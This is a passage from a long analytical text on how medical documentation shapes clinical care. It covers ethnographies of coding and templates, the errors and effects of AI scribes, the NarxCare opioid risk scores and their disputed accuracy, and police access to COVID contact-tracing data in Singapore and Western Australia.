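Marc Berg, who studied hospital records in the 1990s, argued that doctors do much of their thinking by reading and writing. The tired woman in the earlier consultation may talk for five minutes about her stairs, her sleep and her knee. To write "breathless on exertion, two months, ibuprofen most days", her doctor has to turn that talk into a problem with an obvious next step. In *Lessons from a Dinosaur*, Berg describes paper and electronic records as transforming medical work by accumulating entries and coordinating events. On a hospital fluid chart, for example, nurses record what a patient drinks and passes over a day, and a doctor who saw none of it uses the total to decide whether to give more fluid.

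*The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record*, which Berg wrote with Geoffrey Bowker, goes further and argues that the record helps to produce the patient's body as well as represent it. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because an ulcer bleeds whatever anyone writes. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that clinicians act on the patient as the record describes them, and that a different way of keeping the record would lead clinicians to notice and treat different things.

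Official records also leave out much of what nurses write. In *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, Ngin divided nurses' recordkeeping into administrative and clinical. Most of the administrative documents went into the patient's medical record, but most of the clinical ones did not, even though nurses found the clinical ones more useful.

### Clerks who make clinical judgments

*Caring for the patient, caring for the record* (Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh, 2015) is the most detailed study of how information gets into an electronic record. Deborah Swinglehurst spent 187 hours observing doctors, nurses, receptionists and administrators in two English general practices in 2007 and 2008, four months in each. Much of the work concerned codes, the standard terms that let a computer find, for example, every patient with diabetes. Some doctors and nurses entered codes during consultations,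 but at one practice administrators did much of the coding afterward, from letters and old notes.

Managers usually regard coding patient records as routine clerical work. Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh found that it depended on judgments about diagnosis, individual doctors' habits and health policy. One administrator put more effort into working out whether a patient had an irregular heartbeat than into finding the exact code for an old operation, because she understood that the heartbeat mattered more.

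Doctors had told the administrators to list only "significant" problems in patients' summaries, which at first excluded chickenpox. The administrators argued that chickenpox could matter in pregnancy and got it included. They then began to classify other minor problems as significant too. One explained that doctors took a printed summary on home visits, which left out anything marked as minor. The administrators' choice of category therefore determined which problems a doctor saw on the printout.

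Doctors made similar choices. An elderly man came back after an X-ray confirmed osteoarthritis in his hands. After he left, the doctor noticed that nobody had listed the condition and decided not to add it, saying, "I just think he's got a lot of diagnoses already". The diagnosis stayed in the free text, where later doctors would be less likely to find it.

The UK's device regulator would treat software that suggested the osteoarthritis code as administrative, which is reasonable for a single code. But the doctor might well have accepted a suggestion on the screen, and over the years such additions would make a patient's summary longer and its important entries harder to spot.

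Payment also affected the codes. A national scheme paid practices for meeting recorded targets and provided about 30% of their income. At one practice, the software that searched for these targets had listed more than 200 patients as severely mentally ill and due for a review, because their records contained codes for recurrent depression. A doctor edited the records by hand so that the practice would not lose money. The edits were defensible, because the target was meant for illnesses such as psychosis, but they changed the patients' depression codes when the patients' illness had not changed. This is a reason to be cautious about the Massachusetts study in which visits with AI scribes produced fewer depression codes.

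### Required fields and the questions nurses ask

The researchers in the two practices also watched or filmed 36 reviews of chronic illness led by nurses, who worked through on-screen templates with a field for each item they had to record. In one review, the patient was an 86-year-old man who was very deaf and could barely walk. The nurse told him the practice had called him in about his heart and asked how often he used his angina tablets. He said he seldom did, because he could only crawl along. She moved on to the next drug and recorded neither his difficulty walking nor his deafness.

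Angina usually comes on with effort, so a man who hardly moves may need few tablets however bad his heart is. His answer could look reassuring in the angina field, and only his remark about crawling would explain why he needs so few.

In another review, a nurse told the mother of a two-year-old that nobody could be certain of asthma at his age, which relieved her. The nurse then filled in the template line by line. The resulting record included several asthma codes and noted that the boy had never smoked, but it didn't mention the doubt about the diagnosis. The codes would also trigger regular invitations to the asthma clinic. Another patient had to attend a heart review in the same week as a hospital cardiology appointment, because the practice did not always hear from the hospital and wanted its own records up to date.

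The forms did not force any of this. One nurse spent the first ten minutes of an asthma review facing her patient and taking notes on paper, then filled in the template together with him. Another got her employers to double her diabetes appointments to 30 minutes so that she would have time for the patient as well as the form.

*Effectiveness and perceptions of using templates in long-term condition reviews*, a review of 24 studies, reports that nurses and health care assistants felt they had to "obey" templates, while general practitioners were happier to override them. A required field is likely to influence care most when the person filling it in has the least authority to skip it. AI tools that prompt for missing information could have the same uneven effect.

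Documentation requirements can shape care in hospitals too. Kelly, Quance and colleagues (2024) studied how labor nurses monitor a baby's heartbeat, using institutional ethnography, which traces how forms and rules written elsewhere direct daily work. The forms required biophysical data, and nurses focused on the monitoring equipment and gave much less attention to supporting the woman in labor. Fear of lawsuits also encouraged the monitoring, so the forms were probably only part of the cause.

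### Notes written for billing

American clinics also fill in fields because they use the record to justify the bill. *Electronic Health Records and the Disappearing Patient*, by Linda Hunt and colleagues, draws on observations in outpatient specialty clinics, where clinicians had a long list of items to document at each consultation. They argue that most of the system was not directly relevant to clinical care, and that it pushed clinicians toward administration and turned the patient into a set of standard conditions and goals with no personal story.

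Anthropology News describes a doctor opening the chart of a hypothetical patient. It lists a seizure, chronic fatigue syndrome, "headache, unspecified" and "other fatigue". The doctor has 20 minutes to find out what kind of seizure it was and whether the headache and fatigue are separate problems or part of the syndrome. The codes were precise enough for billing, but the next doctor has to start the diagnosis again. The clinical notes, which the doctor writes after hours, contain more detail.

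Billing can also lead physicians to document things that did not happen. Researchers at UCLA became suspicious of emergency physicians' notes that implied long bedside examinations, which are rare in emergency departments. They compared the notes with the care the physicians actually gave and found that half of the content may be inaccurate (UCLA Health, *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*). Notes may be less exaggerated since billing rules changed in 2021.

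Hunt and colleagues' picture of a patient without a story does not fit every kind of record. In *Cooperative Epistemic Work in Medical Practice*, Bansler, Havn and colleagues analyzed physicians' clinical notes and found that successive doctors had built up a shared account of how the patient's illness developed. The findings may differ because coded fields and billing lists break an illness into items, while free-text notes can connect them. AI scribes write free text, so they could restore some of the story, but only if they identify the right connections.

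### How entries become the patient's history

Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh noticed that staff tended to treat the electronic record as the authority on a patient's past, even when the patient was in the room and remembered it differently. Mistakes in the record can therefore become hard to correct.

In one of the filmed diabetes reviews, a man said he drank a whiskey a day. The nurse had first recorded 14 units of alcohol, copied from the previous year's entry. After he left, she changed the figure to 7, which assumes each glass was a single measure. He had also told her he was bored with life and had given up beer and much else. The record showed the 7 units and a completed depression screen. A doctor reading it a year later would see a precise number and no reason to ask about the size of the glass or the boredom.

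AI scribes can more quickly turn a remark into part of a patient's recorded medical history. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) studied 17 family doctors around Toronto in the fall of 2024. They shadowed five for up to four hours each, and the other 12 walked the researchers through their usual routine. When one patient mentioned heartburn in passing, the software listed it as the primary diagnosis. When another said that his wife's leg hurt, the software included her leg pain in his note.

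The doctors caught both mistakes. The same software could also leave out the most important information. One doctor discussed weight loss and blood pressure with a woman who had metastatic cancer. The note omitted the cancer because they both knew about it and neither had mentioned it.

Doctors' own notes are a poor standard for judging AI scribes. The Regenstrief Institute describes a study at five Veterans Affairs clinics in the Midwest that compared transcripts of primary care conversations with clinicians' notes. The notes omitted most of the issues patients raised themselves, and nearly half contained information or observations not in the transcript. Some of that material was probably legitimate, such as what the clinician saw during an examination. But the omissions suggest that a scribe that faithfully recorded patients' concerns could improve on many existing notes.

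### Workarounds and the limits of system logs

Staff often keep a system running by doing things its designers did not plan for. Park, Pine and Chen's *Local–Universality* studied the emergency and the labor and delivery departments of one hospital after it introduced a new electronic record. Staff in each department developed informal ways of documenting that suited their work. Moser (2005) found that the planners of an electronic record in a Norwegian hospital had a very narrow idea of what counted as information. Their system excluded much of what staff relied on, so staff had extra work and depended more on other ways of sharing information.

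These workarounds matter because the official record can look complete without them. Pine and Mazmanian (2014), in *Institutional logics of the EMR*, call records that meet every formal requirement but don't match what happened "'perfect' but inaccurate accounts." In an extreme example, a malpractice case described in *Time-stamped EMR entries turn cases from defensible to candidates for settlement* (2014), a nurse had entered standard observations about a patient's condition in advance throughout a shift, so the chart would have shown regular, normal entries.

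In that case the system's log revealed the problem because it recorded when the nurse typed each entry. Logs work well for this kind of check and cover every patient with little effort, whereas an ethnographer can watch only one room at a time. However, a log shows when somebody filled in a field, but seldom why they did so or what they decided not to write.

At one of the English practices, for example, administrators distrusted the doctors' brief summaries and agreed with the manager to mark them with a different code. Everyone at the practice understood the code to mean that a doctor had done the work, but it had no such meaning elsewhere. Similarly, an analyst with a complete log of the osteoarthritis consultation would see a free-text entry without a code and would probably assume the doctor had forgotten to add one, when the doctor had left it out deliberately.

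*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, 2026) reports on a 2025 pilot in the English Midlands, drawing on interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observation covering 29 consultations. In one hospital clinic that used a stand-alone AI scribe, a researcher watched a clinician copy the patient's medical history, current medications and test results by hand from the record into the scribe. Approvals and logs could easily miss this, so a hospital that had approved the tool for recording conversations might not know that it was also receiving information from the patient's record.

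The Toronto study also supports the suspicion that visits with a scribe are different kinds of visits from those without one. Some doctors left the scribe off when they expected a patient to find it stressful, and some patients asked for it to be off when they discussed something sensitive. Nobody had a formal policy on when to leave it off.

### What changes when software takes the notes

If writing is part of a doctor's thinking, handing the writing to software should remove some of that thinking. Huang and colleagues heard doctors describe this. One used to look at the note while typing, ask "Why does my note look so short?" and realize that a group of questions was missing. With a scribe, the doctor might notice the gap only after the patient had gone home. Five of the 17 doctors said they remembered patients less well. One who had relied on short notes as a prompt used to recall a visit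 within 15 seconds of rereading them, but could not do this with the software's notes. A general practitioner in the English pilot reported a similar loss, saying that reading that once took 20 seconds now took five minutes.

Scribes also changed what doctors said. In the English pilot, the software often missed the reasoning behind a clinician's questions, so clinicians spoke their reasoning aloud, and some worried that they sounded "like a parrot". In Toronto, doctors described their findings during examinations, which ten of the 17 thought helped patients understand. But doctors would rather not say some things in front of the patient. One doctor told a woman that she had a lump that needed further investigation, and only later wrote that it was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. A note based on the scribe alone would have lacked the most urgent information.

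Ten of the Toronto doctors also said they listened better, and two noticed more body language. Looking at the patient can reveal rapid breathing or a guarded limb, so using a scribe may give a doctor one aid to diagnosis while removing another. These interviews cannot show which effect is larger, especially since 12 of the 17 doctors had used scribes for less than six months.

Human scribes require some of the same adjustments, since the doctor has to attend to the patient and the scribe at once. But Huang and colleagues point out that a person can ask what the doctor meant and understand a gesture, while the software only listens. This might be why only the AI scribes in the Massachusetts study were associated with fewer depression diagnoses, though nobody has tested that explanation. Reviewing a draft also does not fully replace writing one. According to Medical Economics (2026), a UK review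 concluded that scribes have physicians edit notes rather than write them, with consequences for professional practice and training.

### How far the fieldwork can be trusted

Ethnographers choose sites for what they can learn there, so their findings may not be typical. Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh gained access to both practices through doctors who worked in them, and drew mostly on the one that was keener on technology. They observed the practices in 2007 and 2008, when the software was much simpler. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on what doctors told them, and doctors may misjudge their own memory or attention.

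The interpretations are also open to dispute. In the heart review, the template may have left no room for the old man's troubles, or the nurse may have been making sure she covered his heart drugs in the limited time she had. Several nurses in the same practices said they would forget things without the templates. None of these studies followed patients to see whether they fared worse, so the fieldwork gives good evidence that documentation influences what clinicians ask and write, but little evidence about how often this harms anyone.

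Paper and poorly connected records also caused harm. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* found that clinicians lacked a key piece of information for 15% of 1,161 patients. Of those patients, 32% had their care delayed or disrupted and 20% faced a risk of harm. In *Outcome evaluation of technical strategies on reduction of patient waiting time*, staff and patients at a Tanzanian hospital said that electronic records had ended the problem of lost files and test results. Electronic systems can still hide information. In *Physicians' Perceptions of Information Quality and Access*, a surgeon recalled a colleague reassessing an emergency patient from scratch because the colleague could not see the surgeon's note, which was already in the system.

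Greenhalgh also led a 2009 review of research on electronic records, which concluded that they may make secondary work such as audit and billing more efficient but clinical work less efficient. That fits the fieldwork, but the effect depends on what a record's designers want it to do. *Impact of a comprehensive review template on personalised care in general practice* evaluated a template that covered all of a patient's long-term conditions together and left room for the patient's own priorities. Researchers recruited 32 English practices and helped half of them to use it. Patients received a more complete assessment of their needs, and the number of consultations did not rise. A form like that might have prompted the 86-year-old man's nurse to ask about his walking.

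## Prescription databases that became patient risk scores

American states built their prescription drug monitoring programs mainly for police and regulators, and only later required doctors to consult them. These databases record the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. A private company now uses the records to calculate risk scores for patients, and some patients say clinicians have refused them pain relief because of their scores.

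### From police records to required checks

The first prescription monitoring program began in New York in 1914, according to Oliva's *Dosing Discrimination* (2022), a legal analysis of the databases. Pharmacists had to send the state a record of each prescription for drugs such as morphine and cocaine. New York relaxed the rule three years later, partly out of fear that it was feeding the illegal market. California's program, which its Bureau of Narcotic Enforcement set up in 1939, has run the longest. Doctors there wrote prescriptions on triplicate forms, so the prescriber, the pharmacist and the state each had a copy.

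In the 1970s New York began using computers to detect overprescribing. Patients and physicians sued, but in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld the practice as a reasonable use of the state's "broad police powers" (Hussain and Bowker, 2021, *Phenotyping as disciplinary practice*). Federal grants, which the Justice Department began offering in 2003, spread similar programs to other states, and 27 states adopted them between 2000 and 2010.

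During the same decade, states gave doctors access to the databases through websites. No state required doctors to check them before prescribing until 2007, but by 2019 Oliva counted 27 that did. When California's requirement began in October 2018, doctors had to check before a patient's first opioid prescription and every four months afterward. Since October 2021, federal law has required doctors to check the databases before prescribing controlled drugs to patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

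Suppose the tired woman's doctor tells her to stop taking ibuprofen, which may be making her stomach bleed, and considers prescribing an opioid for her knee for a few days. The database will show the doctor which controlled drugs she has received, how much, when, and from whom, but not why they were prescribed. An emergency physician told Hussain and Bowker that "you can make some assumptions simply because you don't know".

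### How the scores work

The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy built the first scoring software, NARxCHECK, to get more clinicians to use the databases. Appriss Health, now called Bamboo Health, bought the software in 2014 and developed it into NarxCare. More than 20 states and five of the six largest pharmacy chains now use it, according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*.

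Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) explains the two kinds of score. Narx Scores describe a patient's exposure to narcotics (mostly opioids), sedatives and stimulants, with one score for each. The software counts the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and overlapping prescriptions over four periods, from the last two months to the last two years. It ranks each count against other patients in the state's database on a scale from 0 to 99, averages the four periods, and then takes a weighted average of the factors. The company's example for a narcotic score works like this:

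| Factor | Average rank | Weight | Rank × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose | 84 | 3 | 252 |
| Sedative dose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by 8 gives 63, the first two digits of the score. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, here two, so the clinician sees 632. About 1% of patients score 600 or more.

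The score is simple to calculate but easy to misread. A patient on a high dose from one doctor can get the same middling score as a patient on a low dose from many. Bamboo Health also gives anyone who takes only sedatives a small narcotic score, as a reminder that sedatives and opioids are dangerous together. If the tired woman takes a prescribed sleeping pill, her doctor may see a narcotic score even if she has never taken an opioid.

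The Overdose Risk Score, which also runs from 000 to 999, comes from a statistical model that Bamboo Health trained on data from more than 5,000 people in a Midwestern state who had died of accidental overdoses and 500,000 patients of similar age and sex who had not. The 2023 version has nine inputs, all from the prescription database. The patient's total opioid dose over the past year carries the most weight, 25% to 30%. That total includes buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, so a treatment that protects a patient from overdose can raise the score. Bamboo Health tells clinicians to check for this in the prescription details.

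Many health systems display Narx Scores in the header of the patient's chart or beside the vital signs, and Bamboo Health encourages clinicians to look at them early in the visit. The company also warns repeatedly that the scores should "aid, not replace" medical judgment and should never be the only reason to give or refuse a drug. Still, a doctor who has already seen a score of 632 may interpret the patient's account of the pain differently.

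### Why a number that decides nothing carries weight

Oliva argues that the law leaves clinicians little choice but to take the scores seriously. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses the same databases to find doctors who appear to overprescribe, and a doctor under suspicion can lose a license or go to prison. Surveys she cites found that prescribers consider it legally riskier to prescribe too much pain medication than too little. Refusing to prescribe to a high-scoring patient is legally safer, because a doctor who prescribes must justify ignoring the warning if something goes wrong.

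An investigation can do lasting damage to a doctor who is later acquitted. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes the case of Lesly Pompy, a Michigan pain specialist who said data systems had contributed to the case against him. Police and federal agents raided his office in 2016, his license was suspended a year later, and prosecutors charged him in 2018. A jury acquitted him of all charges, but he was still trying to get his license back when the article was published.

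Hussain and Bowker reanalyzed interviews with 16 pain and emergency physicians in California, where the prescription database began as a police tool. They concluded that a record doctors read as a patient's misbehavior looks to the police like misconduct by the doctor. One pain specialist had denied opioids to a man who mentioned an addiction long in his past, because if the man relapsed and died, "I could literally go to jail for murder". The researchers found only a handful of such prosecutions in a news search, but a few well-publicized cases may be enough to make other doctors cautious.

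Doctors pass the pressure on to patients, often through written agreements. A model agreement from the American Academy of Family Physicians requires patients to take a urine test whenever asked and to file a police report if they misplace their medicine. Patients who break the agreement can lose their prescriptions and possibly their doctor.

This is good evidence of how some doctors think, but Hussain and Bowker interviewed no police officers and relied on documents for the police's side. They also say they sympathized more with the doctors. The doctors they interviewed worked from a list of prescriptions without scores. One had testified in court more than once about how to read that list, and Hussain and Bowker expect a score with an official threshold to leave less room for that kind of interpretation. In separate interviews that they cite, with 93 physicians at three medical conferences,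 doctors also worried that scores would come to outweigh clinical judgment.

Pharmacists can also refuse to fill a prescription, and most of the large chains give them NarxCare. Oliva argues, citing the sociologist Elizabeth Chiarello's research on pharmacists, that pharmacies have begun to police opioid prescribing. A pharmacist may therefore weigh a patient's score even after a doctor has decided to prescribe despite it.

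### What patients report

Elizabeth Amirault, who has several painful bone and nerve conditions, told KFF Health News that she was at an Indiana hospital in August 2022, waiting for a scan before a hip replacement, when a nurse practitioner said, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She had never heard of the score. If she remembers the conversation correctly, the nurse practitioner refused her narcotics because of the score, which Bamboo Health tells clinicians not to do.

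Bev Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a group for people with chronic pain, says many patients have lost access to their medication and some have turned to illegal sources. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has warned that practices have dismissed patients because of prescription data, and that secret scoring formulas could produce biased results.

These accounts can't show how often patients lose prescriptions because of a score, because people who have lost one are more likely to join a support group than people whose doctors saw the score and prescribed anyway. A clinician who had already decided to refuse might also find it easier to blame the score. But the harm is serious when it occurs, because stopping opioids abruptly can cause withdrawal, depression and suicidal thoughts. Researchers have also linked forced dose reductions to a higher risk of overdose, the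 danger the scores are meant to lower.

### The case for a first screen

Bamboo Health defends NarxCare as one input among several. The clinician still has the patient's history, the examination and the full list of prescriptions. The software can also make a long list easier to understand, and many doctors have struggled with the databases' own reports. In one of the company's examples, an 81-year-old woman arrives confused after a fall, and the doctor learns from her scores that she takes both opioids and sedatives. Either the drugs or withdrawal from them might explain her condition.

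The company also points to a peer-reviewed 2021 study by Cochran and colleagues. They recruited 1,523 people collecting opioid prescriptions at 19 Kroger pharmacies in Ohio and Indiana, according to Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2022). They compared each person's narcotic score with a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use, and set thresholds for low, moderate and high risk. They concluded that the score could be a "useful initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener".

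A first screen can tolerate some errors because it only has to show who deserves a closer look. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 13%. Agreement with the questionnaire was modest, with a kappa of 0.35. The people most likely to get falsely high scores had more severe pain or were widowed, retired, disabled or on leave from work. A false alarm takes up a few minutes if it leads to a conversation, but if it leads to a refusal, much of the harm falls on people in severe pain.

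The study also supports less than the company's title for it suggests. It tested only the narcotic score, not the Overdose Risk Score. The questionnaire relies on self-reported drug use, and the study did not follow participants to see who overdosed. Oliva adds that it left out people taking buprenorphine and people with complex chronic pain, who are among those a wrong score could harm most.

### How accurate is the overdose score?

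Bamboo Health reported that the Overdose Risk Score had a precision of 75%, meaning that 75 of every 100 patients it flagged went on to overdose.

In *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (npj Digital Medicine, 2026), Wang, Stofer and colleagues tried to rebuild the model from the company's description. They used California's prescription database and a large set of insurance claims, and tried several kinds of model, some with extra information such as age and neighborhood income. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the company's 0.75, so at best about a third of the patients their models flagged had the outcome.

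This large gap is not a fair measure of NarxCare's accuracy. Wang and colleagues did not have records of overdose deaths, so they predicted who would receive medication for opioid addiction in the California data and diagnoses of opioid-related harm in the claims data. They also had no access to Bamboo Health's model or data. They say they are not claiming the company's scores are wrong, and suggest that it may have used undisclosed inputs or processing, or that information about the outcomes may have leaked into its training data.

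There is a simpler explanation for much of the gap, which is that precision depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Bamboo Health also reported that its model flagged 57% of the people who died and wrongly flagged 19% of those who did not. Those figures yield a precision of 75% only if about half of the people in the test had died:

| | Deaths | Survivors | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Precision |
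|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the sample died | 100 | 100 | 57 | 19 | 75% |
| One in 100 died | 100 | 9,900 | 57 | 1,881 | 3% |

The second row has the same proportion of deaths as the company's training data, and fatal overdoses are probably even rarer among real patients. Only about 1% of patients in Wang and colleagues' California data had the outcome, so low precision is unsurprising. The reconstruction therefore does not show that Bamboo Health's model is worse than advertised. But the 75% figure is not a useful guide for doctors either, since nearly all the patients they see with a flagged score will not die of an overdose.

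The company's own follow-up is more damaging. It tested the model on about 400 people who died and 32,000 other patients in a different state, from 2017 to 2023. The model flagged 63% of the people who died, but also 59% of those who did not, which is barely better than chance. More than half of the people who died had scores in the lowest band, below 200. Patients with the highest scores were still more likely to have died, at about 4% of those who scored 600 or more compared with 1% of those below 200.

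Bamboo Health attributes the decline mainly to changes in the epidemic. Illegal opioids, which don't appear in a prescription database, now cause many more of the deaths, and more patients take buprenorphine, which inflates the score. The company recommends a newer version of the model that it says performs better, but its 2023 overview gives no figures for that version. The problem is not limited to NarxCare, since *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (2023) notes that few of the tools that estimate overdose risk have been validated.

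Even an accurate risk score would not show doctors how to respond to a patient's risk. Oliva describes a study by the economist Angela Kilby, who built a model similar to NarxCare from insurance claims and examined what happened when doctors cut opioid prescribing across the board. Patients with high scores did not benefit more from the cuts than patients with low ones. Kilby did not test NarxCare itself, but her result is a reason to doubt that doctors should refuse opioids to high-scoring patients.

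### What the formula contains

Oliva feared that NarxCare also drew on criminal records, histories of sexual trauma, cash payments and the distance patients travel, all of which would penalize people who are poor, Black or female. Bamboo Health denies that the software has ever held criminal or sexual assault histories, and says it does not use payment method. None of these factors is among the nine inputs the company published in 2023, so Oliva appears to be mistaken about the current formula, but the company had disclosed much less when she wrote. In March 2022 the California Society of Addiction Medicine complained to the state's justice department that only the company knew exactly how it derived the overdose score (CSAM 2022).

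But her concern about unequal effects doesn't depend on those inputs, because the scores still count prescribers and pharmacies, and sick people often need several of each. Buonora and colleagues cite a study in which 20% of patients who met a common definition of "doctor-and-pharmacy shopping" had cancer. One of Bamboo Health's own examples is a man with back pain who had seen 17 prescribers in a year, and the company points out that the cause may be a clinic with rotating staff or poor access to regular care.

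### Two petitions to the FDA

Nobody had to show the FDA that the scores were accurate before states adopted them, though Oliva argues that the agency already has the power to require such evidence. In draft guidance from 2019, the FDA said it intended to oversee software that identifies signs of opioid addiction but does not explain its inputs. The exemption for clinical decision support depends partly on whether clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation, so the publication of NarxCare's inputs in September 2023 probably strengthened the case for exempting it. But Wang and colleagues point out that, under FDA guidance, software does not qualify for the exemption if it produces a risk score for a disease.

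The company has also changed how it describes the product. In one brochure, Bamboo Health (2022) advertised "predictive risk scores", and in another, Bamboo Health (2022) said that prescribing decisions "can be based partly on objective insight into potential drug misuse". It now says that the overdose score "does not predict" whether anyone will overdose. Yet it built the score from data on people who had died of overdoses, to indicate the likelihood of an overdose death. A doctor who reads a number called an Overdose Risk Score will probably take it as a prediction.

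The Center for U.S. Policy, a nonprofit, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to declare NarxCare a misbranded device, send the company a warning letter and begin a mandatory recall. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reports that the group argued NarxCare should count as a device because of how it helps clinicians decide whether a patient gets painkillers. The FDA received the petition on May 1 and closed it on July 21. Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* reports that the agency rejected it as "not within the scope" of the petition process. The FDA said a citizen petition cannot trigger enforcement, according to Inside Health Policy, but that it would look into the information. It did not decide whether NarxCare is a device.

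The Doctor Patient Forum filed a second petition in March 2025, asking the FDA to classify NarxCare as a medical device and regulate it. This request avoids the procedural objection to the first petition. At the end of April 2026, the FDA's list of petitions showed no response.

### Who authorized each step

| Step | Kind of drift | Who authorized it |
|---|---|---|
| States let clinicians search the databases | Added function | State legislatures and agencies |
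| States and Congress require clinicians to search them | Decision influence, deliberately | State legislatures and Congress |
| NarxCare adds risk scores | Added function | State database administrators and health systems |
| A clinician weighs a score with other evidence | Decision influence | Bamboo Health intends this use |
| A clinician refuses a drug because of the score alone | Off-purpose use | Nobody, and Bamboo Health warns against it |

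Lawmakers took the first two steps in public, where opponents could object. The third step changed the most, because it turned a pharmacy's dispensing record into a judgment about a patient, and it was also the easiest to miss. State administrators choose which NarxCare features to switch on, and a score could look like a convenience to clinicians who already had to check the database on the same screen. This is close to function creep in Koops's sense, especially for patients like Amirault, who learned that the score existed when it counted against her.

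Bamboo Health's *Co-Rx Clarity* describes a newer indicator that identifies patients who might need medication to reverse an overdose. This is a gentler use of the data, since it prompts a doctor to offer the medication. But the company promotes the indicator as removing "subjective judgment" from the assessment of overdose risk, which is hard to reconcile with its advice that scores should support judgment.

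Researchers are also testing other uses for the NarxCare score. In *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, Khan, Emara and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could predict how 5,424 patients would fare after a hip replacement. They linked scores above 100 to smaller improvements and less satisfaction. No patient in the study was denied surgery because of a score. If surgeons began using the score to choose patients, they would be going beyond its stated purpose, because Bamboo Health says it is only for helping clinicians judge the risk of an overdose death.

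Bamboo Health advises patients who think a clinician has wrongly denied them medication to speak to the clinician, the state's database administrator or the state medical board. The medical board can also discipline doctors for prescribing too many opioids.

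## Contact-tracing apps, DNA databases and police access

Prescription data moved from the police into clinics, but during the COVID-19 pandemic personal data moved the other way. People in several countries gave health officials details of their contacts and movements to help contain the virus, and police then asked for the records. Some governments had only promised that nobody would use the data for anything else, while others had put the limit into law. Apple and Google relied on design, building a system that collected very little data centrally. A hospital that approves a tool only for paperwork can limit its use in the same ways, so it helps to know which limits held.

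### Singapore's promise

Singapore's TraceTogether app used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. The phone stored the records in encrypted form and deleted them after 25 days. If a user tested positive, the records went to the Ministry of Health, whose contact tracers used them to find people to quarantine.

In a reply to parliament on June 5, 2020, the minister in charge of the TraceTogether app said that its data "is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020). Another minister had given the same assurance in writing a day earlier, according to the news site Mothership (2021).

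But Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already let police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and no law exempted TraceTogether. Christopher de Souza, a member of parliament, asked about this in December. On January 4, a junior home affairs minister confirmed in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021) that police could obtain the data. The next day, Balakrishnan admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (Balakrishnan, 2021) that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his assurance.

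Storing the records on phones didn't prevent this, because police could order a person to hand over their phone or the wearable token the government gave out as an alternative. The app also registered each user's national identity number, so officials could attach names to the contacts.

In a statement on its digital ministry's site, MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government acknowledged its error, and parliament passed a law on February 2. Public agencies could use the data only for contact tracing, except that police could use it to investigate seven categories of serious offense, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. According to MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), these limits overrode every other law, and an official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000,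 two years in prison, or both. The law broke the 2020 promise, but it gave police less access than they already had by law.

Balakrishnan defended the exception by arguing that police can already obtain bank and phone records, and that it would be unreasonable to put any data out of their reach when lives are at stake. He had a point, but people had agreed to carry the app on different terms. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong later told the BBC, "We should have said so upfront."

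The disclosure did not visibly reduce participation, which the government put at 78% of residents on January 5 and more than 80% of the population on February 1. However, the later figure counts people who had downloaded the app or collected a token, some of whom may have stopped using them.

Police had asked for TraceTogether data once, over a murder in May 2020. In *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Tan, 2021), Tan said the request produced nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*, from a Washington think tank, instead reports that ministers admitted the data had already been used as evidence. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government shut the system down in early 2024 and deleted the data, except for records from this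 case, which police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction. Police therefore evidently obtained some data, perhaps from another person's device.

### Western Australia's check-in app

Western Australia's SafeWA app, launched on November 25, 2020, recorded the places people visited instead of their contacts. People scanned a code at the entrance to a café or stadium, and the state's Health Department could see who had been there and when. The government said the records would be kept for 28 days and "not used for any other purpose". *When Trust Fails Purpose* (Morris and Bunn, 2023) describes what happened next.

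From December 5, people had to register when entering certain venues, by app or on paper, with penalties of up to 12 months in prison or a fine of A$50,000. A week later, Nick Martin, a former leader of the Rebels motorcycle gang, was murdered at a Perth racetrack. Police feared reprisals and wanted witnesses. Within two days they had an order requiring the Health Department to produce a "business record", and on December 23 they received details of 1,639 check-ins.

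Morris and Bunn doubt that a check-in is a business record, but the state's lawyers accepted that it was. The department therefore had to comply with the order, because disobeying it without a reasonable excuse is an offense, while breaking the government's promise was not. The app's original privacy policy had mentioned that the law might require the department to disclose data.

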